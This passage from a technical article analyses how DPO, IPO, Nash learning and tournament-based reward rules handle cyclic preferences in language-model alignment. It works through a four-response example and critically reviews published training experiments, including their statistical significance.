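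The results for reward models carry over to DPO, because the trained policy contains an implicit Bradley-Terry model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, write the policy that DPO reaches as

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit. The formula requires a finite fit, which exists when a chain of preferences, each held by at least one rater, leads from every response to every other. With soft labels, meaning the judge's probabilities, the example meets this condition.

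If the reference policy produces the four answers equally often and β is 1, DPO on soft labels trains a policy that produces A 22% of the time, B 52%, C 18% and D 9%. At β = 0.1, the policy produces B more than 99.9% of the time. The Borda order applies to the ratio of each response's probability to its probability under the reference policy, so the response with the highest Borda score can still be rare if the reference policy rarely produces it.

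With hard labels, meaning verdicts without probabilities, A, B and C each win twice, so they get equal scores. DPO keeps their probabilities in the same proportions as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. D never wins, so lowering its probability always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and training pushes D's probability towards zero. More generally, hard labels push the probability of every response outside the top cycle towards zero.

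Hard labels also make the result sensitive to single verdicts. If the judge preferred D to A and its other verdicts stayed the same, B and C would still have two wins each, but A and D would have one each. The fitted odds of B or C against A or D would be 3 to 1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, A's share would fall from one third to 12.5%, and with β = 0.1 it would fall almost to zero. B and C would get equal shares, although the judge prefers B to C with 90% probability.

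Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Its offline version, which uses a fixed dataset, minimises

$$\sum_{y \ne z}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)} - \frac{P(y \succ z)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Each pair appears in both orders, and its two terms together are smallest when the gap between the two logarithms is $(P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12)/\tau$. No policy can match these targets around a cycle, but the least-squares compromise gives each response the average of its targets. With $n$ responses and Borda sums $B(y)$, the result is

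$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{B(y)/(\tau n)}$$

Holliday and colleagues call this proportional Borda. They prove the result for raters with complete rankings, and the same algebra works for any table in which the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1.

On soft labels, DPO and IPO therefore put the gains in the same order but spread probability differently. DPO converts a preference into log-odds, which have no upper limit, while IPO uses the probability itself. In the example, with $\tau = 0.1$, IPO gives 12% to A, 78% to B, 8% to C and 2% to D. On hard labels, it gives about a third each to A, B and C, and 0.2% to D.

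### Nash learning

Nash learning, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, sets up a game between two policies instead of scoring responses. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each policy's objective is to have its response preferred. Each also incurs a penalty of $\tau$ times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how far it has drifted. The solution is a policy that does at least as well as any other once the penalty is included.

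Holliday and colleagues give an equation for this policy that makes it easy to compare with DPO:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_z \pi(z)\big[P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)\big]\right)$$

The sum is the average margin by which $y$ beats a response from the policy. It takes the place of a reward, but $\pi$ appears on both sides, so a response's reward depends on what else the policy generates. A's reward would be positive if the policy generated mostly B and negative if it generated mostly C.

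As the penalty shrinks, the solutions approach a maximal lottery. The table applies the formulas to the four-response example with a uniform reference policy.

| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, soft labels, β = 1 | 22% | 52% | 18% | 9% |
| DPO, soft labels, β = 0.1 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| DPO, hard labels, any β | 33% | 33% | 33% | Towards 0 |
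| IPO, soft labels, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 78% | 8% | 2% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 42% | 46% | 9% | 2% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | 71% | 22% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| Maximal lottery | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, B is still the most common answer. A leads only when the penalty is smaller.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty or tied pairs, Nash learning mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Any mixture must include at least three responses, since one of any two would beat the other. They also show that, under the Luce model described earlier, the chance of a Condorcet winner among $n$ responses shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labelers, and almost as fast as $1/n$ with many. They see this as good for diversity, because a policy that mixes responses gives some weight to minority preferences. But the result relies on labels from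 a panel of fixed size. In a large population with the same Luce preferences, the response with the highest Luce weight is a Condorcet winner, so the policy would produce only that response.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the difference on an actual language model. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue. They simulated three equally large groups with the following preferences:

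| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Green |
| 2 | Green | Red | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Green | Red |

Two thirds of this population prefer red to blue, two thirds prefer blue to green, and two thirds prefer green to red. Each of the 2,048 training examples recorded one random person's choice between two random colours. One copy of the model was trained by reinforcement learning against a scalar reward model, and another by self-play, in which the policy competes with its own responses.

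The self-play policy named each colour about a third of the time. The policy with the scalar reward named green every time. All three colours have the same Borda score, so the population's preferences did not favour green. Noise probably gave green a slightly higher reward, which the policy then maximised. On the five-person example, the scalar reward led to red and self-play to blue, as the theory predicts. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they use only one prompt and three one-word answers, so they don't show how large the effect is on ordinary requests.

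### Self-play one step at a time

A developer can't solve the game directly for a language model, because there are too many possible responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approach the solution step by step with an algorithm they call SPPO. At step $t$, each response's probability changes according to how often it beats the current policy:

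$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a response from the current policy, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the multiplicative weights update, a classical method for learning to play a game.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out the procedure. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, the judge compares all pairs, and each response's average result gives an estimate $\hat P$ of its win rate. Training then makes the following loss small:

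$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

The one half appears because SPPO uses $\eta/2$ to approximate the constant that the exact update would subtract to make the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike DPO's loss, SPPO's loss doesn't use pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Wu and colleagues consider that an advantage, because a pairwise loss can widen the gap between two responses without making the preferred one more likely.

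In the example, each response's win rate against a uniform policy is its average result against all four responses, counting a tie with itself. These rates are 51% for A, 70% for B, 48% for C and 31% for D, so the first step favours B. An exact first step from a uniform policy gives the same result as offline IPO with $\tau = 1/\eta$, because the exponents differ only by a constant. With $\eta = 10$, the policy after one step gives A 12%, B 78%, C 8% and D 2%, as shown in the table.

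The policy now mostly writes B, so A has an advantage because it beats B, and on the sixth step A becomes more common than B. C's share is tiny by then, but it begins to grow once A dominates, because C beats A. Eventually C overtakes A, and B returns because it beats C. With steps this large, the policy keeps cycling instead of settling.

The average policy behaves better. Each policy wins exactly half the time against itself, and a standard bound for multiplicative weights limits how much better any fixed response could have done over $T$ steps. If the first policy is uniform over $n$ responses and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies, then

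$$P(y \succ \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{\log n}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

for every response $y$. With four responses, 1,000 steps and $\eta = 0.1$, no response beats the average policy more than about 53% of the time. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the average approaches the maximal lottery, which selects A 73% of the time.

A developer who trains for a few rounds and deploys the last policy doesn't get this average. If the reference policy is fairly even, the result may look more like a Borda policy than a maximal lottery, despite the game-theoretic motivation. To use the average, the developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. Another option is to add the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues note that the latest policy is sure to converge under the original Nash learning algorithm, which has such a penalty, at least when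 each response has its own adjustable probability.

In practice, a penalty can also help keep self-play from exploiting the judge's mistakes. *RSPO* (2025) points out that SPPO's policy can drift far from the reference policy after many rounds, and that a small judge such as PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, may be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses.

### How the sampled responses affect the winner

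A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are in the set. Suppose the candidate set contains eight copies of A and one each of B, C and D. B then loses narrowly to each copy of A, while C beats each copy.

| Response | Borda score with one copy of A | Borda score with eight copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 50.5% |
| B | 77% | 54.5% |
| C | 47% | 56% |
| D | 25% | 35.5% |

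The Borda winner changes from B to C, although the judge still prefers B to C with 90% probability. Seven copies produce a tie. With hard labels, two copies are enough to make C the winner, because C then has three wins and B has two.

The number of copies of each answer can have a large effect on training. If the reference policy generates each of the 11 responses equally often, DPO on soft labels with β = 0.1 produces a policy that generates A about 40% of the time, C 38% and B 22%. With one copy of each answer, the trained policy almost always generates B.

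Exact copies are easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The Bradley-Terry loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, so eight near-copies together count for about as much as one response. The scores barely change when someone adds a near-duplicate, but the developer has to choose a similarity measure, and that choice may determine whether two answers that differ by a single wrong digit count as duplicates.

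The maximal lottery is cloning-consistent, so the eight copies of A would share its 73% probability. If they are paraphrases instead, however similar, and the judge slightly but consistently prefers one, that version can receive the full 73%.

When a developer samples candidates from the policy being trained, the mix of opponents changes during training. As B becomes common, a response's average result depends more on how it does against B, which is why A becomes more likely in self-play. This dependence on the mix of opponents causes both the change of Borda winner and SPPO's movement around the cycle. A fixed set of labelled responses avoids this movement but keeps any duplicates it started with.

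### Objections to Nash learning

Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, the principle that a response shouldn't lose probability when people come to like it more.

Suppose the judge's preference for A over B in the four-response example rises from 55% to 65%. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's share grows with A's margin over B. The lottery changes from 73% A, 18% B and 9% C to 62%, 15% and 23%. A's share falls by 11 percentage points even though the judge now prefers A to B more strongly. C gains because B, the only response that beats it, now loses to A by a wider margin.

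Holliday and colleagues prove that a large enough KL penalty prevents this. Nash learning satisfies monotonicity for all possible preferences if and only if the penalty $\tau$ is at least 3/8. If every rater has a consistent ranking, with or without ties, 1/8 is enough. A pairwise judge may have preferences that no group of consistent raters could produce, so a developer who wants a guarantee for any judge needs the higher value. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tried penalties from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, far below either threshold. But a penalty of 3/8 would remove much of what distinguishes Nash learning, since even at 0.1 the policy in the example writes B more often than A.

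Developers often train in stages, and the result of Nash learning also depends on the order in which they use the data. Suppose that the reference policy is uniform over three responses and one dataset contains a balanced cycle. Training on the cycle changes nothing, because every response does equally well. Training on a second dataset with a single ranking then favours the top response. But if the developer uses the ranking first, the policy is no longer uniform when training on the cycle begins, and the cycle shifts probability towards the response that beats the favourite. In theory, DPO doesn't have this problem, because each dataset multiplies the probabilities by fixed factors, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

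Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to both approaches. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a policy that maximises a Borda-based reward and one that follows the maximal lottery both produce that response every time. If the share falls to 49%, both always produce the other response. Penalties make this change less abrupt. With a uniform reference policy and a 51% preference, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the more popular response a 60% share, and Nash learning at $\tau = 0.01$ gives it 73%. Kim and colleagues would prefer each response's share to reflect how many people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine those numbers, so their method estimates which numbers are compatible with the comparisons.

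### Objections to DPO

DPO satisfies monotonicity for every value of β, but it fails two related principles, positive and negative involvement. Positive involvement requires that adding a voter who ranks a response first doesn't make that response less likely, and negative involvement requires that adding one who ranks it last doesn't make it more likely.

Holliday and colleagues prove the failure with an example that has three responses, X, Y and Z. Three voters rank them X, Z, Y; Z, X, Y; and Z, Y, X. The Bradley-Terry fit makes X about 3.14 times as strong as Y. A fourth voter then ranks them X, Y, Z. This gives X another win over Y, yet X's fitted strength falls to exactly 3 times Y's. The new voter also gives Y its first win over Z, which had looked like the strongest response, and this raises the estimate of Y's strength. If the reference policy almost never writes Z and writes X and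 Y equally often, X's probability falls from 75.9% to 75% at β = 1.

Proportional Borda can't fail this way if its exponent uses total scores. With $n$ responses, the new voter adds $n-1$ points to their top response and at most $n-2$ to any other. Holliday and colleagues therefore argue that DPO is less like Borda than people often assume. Ordinary offline IPO doesn't fully have this guarantee either, because it averages over voters, so each new voter also reduces the weight of earlier ones. They propose a modified loss, Borda-IPO, that uses total scores instead.

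### How often the failures occur

The same study looked for failures in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people ranked four responses to each prompt. It has 1,399 sets of rankings, each from about 17 people on average. The researchers took reference probabilities from real base models and calculated the policy for each set. They then changed or removed one person's ranking and checked whether a response's probability moved by at least one percentage point in the wrong direction.

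Among the sets where one person could make that much difference, DPO failed an involvement test in about 14–20% at β = 0.1 and in up to 22% at β = 0.5. Nash learning's involvement failures reached about 18%. Monotonicity failures occurred in around 5% at $\tau = 0.01$ and in none at $\tau = 0.1$, although the theory doesn't rule them out at that value.

These percentages exclude most of the sets, because one person could make enough difference in only 13 to 332 of them, depending on the settings. DPO therefore failed in at most about 6% of all sets. The typical failure changed a probability by 5 to 10 percentage points, but some changed it by much more. In one case at β = 0.1, adding a person who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7% to over 99%.

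Such extreme swings depend on the reference policy. A base model often assigns nearly all the probability to one of the four responses, and a low β magnifies small changes in the fitted scores until another response becomes the most probable. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's involvement failures were negligible, while Nash learning's were still large.

The outcome depended on the order of the data more often. At $\tau = 0.01$, in at least 18–21% of all sets, the researchers could split the people into two groups whose order changed the outcome of Nash learning. The median change moved at least 35% of the probability to different responses. When they trained actual models, DPO closely matched the calculated policies. Nash learning matched them well overall, but sometimes failed to reach a response that the reference policy almost never produced.

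### When a reward model can't score responses freely

The Borda theorem allows a separate score for each response, but a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that calculate a reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of other convex losses, sometimes fails to find the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle and some choice of weights would reproduce them.

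Even an unrestricted fit can fail this test, as the five-person colour example shows. A model with fixed features can also fail a much weaker test, by giving a response a lower reward than another that everyone ranks below it. An unrestricted fit never does this when people have complete rankings, because the response everyone prefers in a pair always has the higher Borda score. With fixed features, the same weights determine the rewards in every comparison, so getting a unanimous pair wrong may reduce the total loss by improving the fit to other pairs.

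Ge and colleagues show that a loss based on majority-voted labels finds the majority's ranking whenever the features allow it. But they prove that no method that uses only majority verdicts can always respect unanimous preferences in this setting. Their own rule satisfies both requirements by first ruling out rankings that contradict a unanimous preference, then applying a version of the Copeland rule to the rest.

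The theorem describes a simplified reward model, because developers usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the failure of unanimity to richer models. Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a 2026 result that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can restore both properties, so a remedy may be possible within ordinary training.

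## Do different rules produce different trained models in experiments?

Published experiments find small differences between models trained with different rules, and none shows that how the rules treat cycles caused a difference. The most careful experiment compares seven ways of turning the same judge's verdicts into rewards, and six of the seven trained models score within two points of each other. Differences are larger in experiments that also change the number of comparisons, the judge or the training algorithm.

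Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which gives every response a reward instead of selecting one or two. Two rules can therefore assign different rewards even when the verdicts contain no cycle. Suppose a judge ranks four responses consistently. A round robin gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, while a knockout with a random bracket gives them 2, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 wins on average. The table rescales these win counts so that the best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

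| Rule | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Random knockout | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

The knockout gives the best response a much larger lead. If the knockout trained a better model, this larger lead could be the reason, rather than cycles.

### Removing cycles before calculating rewards

Liu and colleagues designed a reward that discards some of the verdicts in each cycle, on the theory that these are mostly random errors. For each prompt, the procedure has four steps:

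1. The judge's verdicts on all the pairs form a comparison graph, in which a tie adds no arrow.
2. An algorithm puts the responses in order. It moves any response that no remaining response beats to the front, and any that beats no remaining response to the back. If there is neither, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front.
3. The algorithm drops every arrow that points backwards in this order.
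4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that are left.

GRPO then standardises the rewards within the group, so only their relative sizes matter. If the verdicts contain no cycle, the algorithm drops none of them, so the procedure changes the rewards only for prompts with a cycle.

In the four-response example, D loses to all the others, so the algorithm ranks it last. A, B and C each have one win and one loss among themselves, so the algorithm must break a three-way tie. If it places A first, B and C follow, and it drops the judge's preference for C over A. The table compares the result with two alternatives.

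| Treatment of the cycle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Drop C over A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reverse C over A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Keeping every verdict treats A, B and C as equally good. Dropping one verdict ranks them, and reversing it instead doubles the gaps between them. The algorithm ignores how confident the judge was, so its choice of which response to place first is arbitrary here. If it had placed C first, it would have dropped the judge's 90% preference for B over C, the strongest verdict in the cycle. With more responses, the other comparisons can help locate a mistaken verdict, as in the simulations described earlier.

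### Seven rewards from one judge

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained five models with each reward, using different random seeds, and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the score is a win rate. Qwen3-14B scored 49.1 before this training. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across the five runs.

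| Reward | How it handles conflicting verdicts | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Keeps them all | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal | Drops a random arrow from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Random reversal | Reverses a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| RankCentrality | Scores responses with a random walk along the arrows | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | Fits the Bradley-Terry model | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
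| HodgeRank | Fits scores by least squares | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cycle removal | Drops the backward arrows | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Cycle removal beats the win rate by 1.3 points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1^2 + 1.0^2}{5}} \approx 0.67$$

With five runs per method, a difference must reach about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, and more after correcting for comparing cycle removal with six alternatives. After that correction, only RankCentrality is clearly worse than cycle removal. Liu and colleagues take the low score for random reversal as confirmation that cycles come from uncertainty and not from firmly held but wrong preferences. But that score is only 0.6 points below the win rate's, less than one standard error, so it is very weak evidence for this.

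After training with RankCentrality, the model's score on writing tasks fell from 55.3 to 49.8, but even this result may be due to an error in the algorithm rather than the rule itself. RankCentrality's random walk should step from losing responses to winning ones, so that it spends most of its time on the best responses. The algorithm printed in the paper steps from winners to losers. If the code does the same, the worst responses would have received the highest rewards.

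HodgeRank provides the most useful comparison. It looks for scores $s$ whose differences match the verdicts as closely as possible, where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie:

$$\min_s \sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2$$

When the judge has compared all $n$ responses with each other, HodgeRank's reward for each response is its wins minus its losses, divided by $n$. Cycle removal would give the same reward if it didn't drop any arrows. The difference between the two methods is 0.4 points, well under one standard error, and is the best available estimate of the effect of removing cycles.

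The other 0.9 points of the gain over the win rate can't come from removing cycles, because neither HodgeRank nor the win rate removes any. If the win rate counts a tie as half a win, it is identical to HodgeRank after standardisation, and the 0.9 points are due to chance. If it counts a tie as zero, the treatment of ties could explain the difference. Ties are more common than cycles. On RewardBench 2, about 8% of comparisons were ties, so if ties were independent, about 39% of four-response sets would contain at least one.

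### Does the gain hold up elsewhere?

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four judge prompts, again with five runs each.

| Cycle rate of the judge prompt | Win rate | Cycle removal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 | 1.2 |
| 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.9 | 1.7 |
| 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 | 1.2 |

The average gain is 1.2 points. If all the runs are independent, its standard error is about 0.33, so cycle removal probably beats the win rate on this benchmark. The gain is also smallest for the prompt with the fewest cycles. That prompt calls for a tie whenever there is any doubt, so if the treatment of ties caused the gains, one might expect this one to be the largest. This is some evidence for an effect of cycles, but the gains are too uncertain to establish a trend, and the test didn't include HodgeRank. The last row uses the same judge prompt as the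 comparison of seven rewards, yet both its scores are about a point lower, a difference nearly as large as the average gain.

With Qwen3-8B and a related training algorithm called GSPO, the gain on Arena-Hard was 0.6 points. Cycle removal stayed ahead at every group size tested, from four to seven responses. Its lead did not grow steadily with group size, even though larger groups should contain many more cycles.

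The largest gains were on the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10. Cycle removal scored 8.06 against 7.58 for the win rate with the larger model, and 7.46 against 6.89 with the smaller one. These gaps are several times their standard errors. But Elo ratings, which keep every verdict, scored 7.87 and 7.31, closing more than half of each gap without removing any cycles. The win rate did unusually badly here, since even having the judge score each response separately gave 7.93 and 7.32. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, cycle removal was 0.12 points ahead with the larger model and 0.02 behind with the smaller one.

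Some other design choices mattered more on Arena-Hard. With the larger model, having the same judge score each response separately gave 48.4, 3.2 points below the pairwise win rate. With the smaller model, which scored 49.2 before training, reinforcement learning with the win rate raised the score to 51.9, while DPO on best-against-worst pairs from the same judge lowered it slightly to 48.8.

### Tournament formats for travel planning

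Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, compared five tournament formats as sources of rewards. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to plan trips using tools such as map and train searches. It wrote eight plans for each request, and Qwen3-Max compared them in pairs, reading each pair in both orders. Every format produced a ranking, which the researchers turned into evenly spaced rewards:

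$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of plans and the best plan has rank 0. This is a good design choice because it spaces the rewards the same way in every format.

One of the formats is a seeded knockout. The model first writes one plan by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares the other seven plans with it to seed the bracket. The strongest seed faces the weakest, so that good plans are less likely to eliminate each other early.

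The benchmark, Open-Travel, has 250 test requests. Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 compared the trained model's plans with a fixed set of baseline plans, and the score is the average win rate.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 plans | Open-Travel score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Comparison with one fixed plan | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random bracket | 14 | 30.2 |
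| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin, counting wins | 28 | 32.9 |

Every format improved the model greatly, and their scores differ by at most 5.1 points. Scores rise with the number of comparisons, so much of that difference could come from more accurate rankings. The seeded knockout and double elimination use the same number of comparisons, but they differ in both seeding and format. The experiment did not include an unseeded knockout or a seeded double elimination, either of which would have separated the effects of seeding and format.

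Seeding the bracket also changes the rule. In the four-response example, a random bracket selects A, B and C equally often. Suppose instead that each response is seeded by its probability of beating a reference response chosen from the set, and the reference is seeded by its average win probability over its three comparisons. B then wins if the reference is B, C or D, and C wins if it is A. Seeding therefore favours B, the Borda winner, because the bracket now depends on the size of each preference.

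Nearly all the differences come from one of the benchmark's five subtasks, searching for nearby places. The seeded knockout scored 69.9 on it and the round robin 66.3, compared with 43.0 for Swiss pairing and 41.3 for comparison with a fixed plan. On the other four subtasks, the same formats averaged 23.2, 24.5, 24.6 and 24.4, respectively. A format that ranked plans better in general should have raised scores on more than one subtask. Each subtask also has only 50 test requests, and the results have no error bars or repeated runs.

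The number of plans per request affected the score more than the format did. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of plans to 16, the seeded knockout's score rose from 32.5 to 41.8. A larger group gives the judge more plans to choose from and the model more examples to learn from under any ranking rule.

When the same judge scored each plan separately, training on its scores produced almost no improvement. Models trained with two standard algorithms reached 16.4 and 17.2. Some of the advantage of pairwise comparison may come from what was judged, because the separate scores covered only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also saw the reasoning and tool use.

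### Repeated knockouts for research reports

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. The model wrote eight reports for each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them against a list of criteria for that question. The main reward counted each report's wins across several randomly drawn knockout tournaments, and the alternative was its win rate over all 28 pairs. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, where the model scored 32.13 before training.

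| Reward | Judge calls per question | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Three knockouts beat the win rate by 6.03 points after one epoch (one pass through the training data), with a quarter fewer judge calls, but they were 2.76 points behind after the second. Four knockouts, which use exactly as many judge calls as the win rate, matched it after one epoch and finished 4.47 points ahead.

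More knockouts should only make the reward less noisy, because the average number of wins varies less as random brackets are added. This doesn't easily explain why a fourth knockout would lower the score by six points after one epoch and raise it by seven after two. Each score comes from a single training run, so the more likely explanation is that runs differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the rule.

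Yang and colleagues also tried five settings in which the judge sees four reports at once and two advance. Across all ten tournament settings, the average after one epoch is 47.1, which is 0.9 points above the win rate, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution with that average and spread would be about 53, so chance alone could explain the top score of 52.28. After two epochs, the average is 51.8, or 1.2 points above the win rate. GDPO, which scores each report separately, had caught up with the win rate by then, at 50.71.

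In the four-response example, many knockouts would give the same reward as the round robin, because A, B and C each average one win and D averages none. A single knockout gives two wins to one member of the cycle, one to another and none to the third. With few repeats, the reward for a prompt with a cycle is therefore partly random, although it favours no member on average. The experiment doesn't show whether this helps or harms training, because the rules also space the rewards differently when there is no cycle.

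### Training with a judge that can represent cycles

Huang and colleagues tested whether their hybrid judge, which combines an ordinary score with a cyclic term, trains a better model. They used it with SPPO, the self-play algorithm described earlier, and with DSPPO, their own variant of SPPO. Training ran for three rounds, with five responses per prompt. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, the model trained with the hybrid judge and DSPPO scored 46.8, compared with 40.9 for the model trained with a Bradley-Terry judge and SPPO. Both judges started from the small model Gemma-2B.

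This 5.9-point difference combines a change of judge with a change of algorithm. The paper also reports a 3.2-point improvement over the best baseline, which implies a baseline of 43.6. No other judge reached that score with SPPO, so it is presumably the hybrid judge's. With the algorithm held fixed, the results would then be as follows:

| Judge, all with SPPO | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.9 |
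| General Preference Model | 42.1 |
| Hybrid | 43.6 (implied) |

The hybrid judge would account for 2.7 points of the gain and the new algorithm for 3.2. Even the 2.7 points don't measure the effect of a rule, because SPPO averages win probabilities over the sampled responses whichever judge provides them. The rule is the same in every row, and only the judge varies. As explained earlier, a cyclic term can also improve a judge whose preferences contain no cycles.

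DSPPO changes how much weight each part of the judge gets. If $s_T$ is the part that comes from the ordinary scores and $s_C$ is the cyclic part, the judge's score in round $t$ is

$$s_t = s_T + s_C + \frac{\lambda\,(s_T - s_C)}{\sqrt t}$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. The first round gives the ordinary part a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0. By the third and last round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. The better algorithm therefore weights the cyclic part less than plain SPPO does, which gives both parts a weight of 1 in every round.

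Tests of other values of $\lambda$ gave consistent results. With a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model scored 41.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 when $\lambda$ was 1, 40.6 when it was 0, and 38.7 when it was −1. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 reverses the schedule, so the first round trains on the cyclic part alone. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern in these scores to the benefit of learning broad quality first and finer distinctions later. A simpler possible explanation is that the cyclic term is the noisier part of the judge. Doubling the ordinary part also makes the judge more decisive, and that alone could speed up training.

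### A test with an objective outcome

Selection formats also affected later training in *WATERFALL*, a system that evolves reward formulas for game-playing and robot agents. At one checkpoint, its king-of-the-hill format chose a different candidate than the round robin did. The researchers then let each format guide the rest of the process in a grid game where the agent must find a key and get past a guardian. The system revised or dropped formulas based on the comparison results, and an agent trained on each surviving formula.

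Swiss pairing produced the best agents, the round robin was competitive, and king of the hill produced weaker ones. The system classified the task as solved after 10 million training steps with Swiss pairing and 50 million with king of the hill. King of the hill was the cheapest format per checkpoint, at $2.97 compared with $8.48 for Swiss pairing and $15.40 for the round robin. However, it cost more overall than Swiss pairing because it needed six checkpoints instead of two.

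This experiment measures whether agents complete the task, so a judge's biases can't inflate the results. Swiss pairing and the round robin agreed on the top three at the later of the two checkpoints described earlier, yet the resulting agents performed differently. The paper attributes Swiss pairing's lead to the whole sequence of selections and revisions, and doesn't claim that it ranks candidates better. If two formats that agree this closely can lead to agents that perform differently, chance could also explain much of the gap between either one and king of the hill. The candidates were computer programs that a model judged from images, so the results may not carry over to written responses.

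### Why the existing results can't settle the question

All these experiments except *WATERFALL* use language models to grade the trained models. In *Tournament-GRPO*, the same model supplied the rewards and the grades, and in *ArenaRL*, the training judge was one of the two graders. A rule that made better use of the judge's biases would therefore look like a better rule. Zhang and colleagues report that their graders agreed with people 73.9% of the time, which supports the large improvements but doesn't validate a lead of one or two points. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used a training judge from one developer and graders from another. This reduces the problem, but models from different developers can still share biases, such as a preference for long answers.

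Cycles are also too rare to have a large effect on an average score. The judge prompt that Liu and colleagues used to compare seven rewards had a cycle rate of 6.7% with four responses. If removing cycles helped only on prompts with cycles, an overall gain of 1.3 points would require a gain of about 19 points on those prompts. With eight responses, perhaps 40% of groups would contain a cycle, and a gain of about 3 points on those would be enough. What the model learns from prompts with cycles might also carry over to other prompts, which would make the effect easier to detect.

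There seem to be no published results for cyclic prompts alone. Researchers who have already compared every pair could produce them from existing data. They could find the test prompts where answers from the trained models and the baseline form a cycle, or train only on the prompts where two rules assign different rewards.

### An experiment that would isolate the rule

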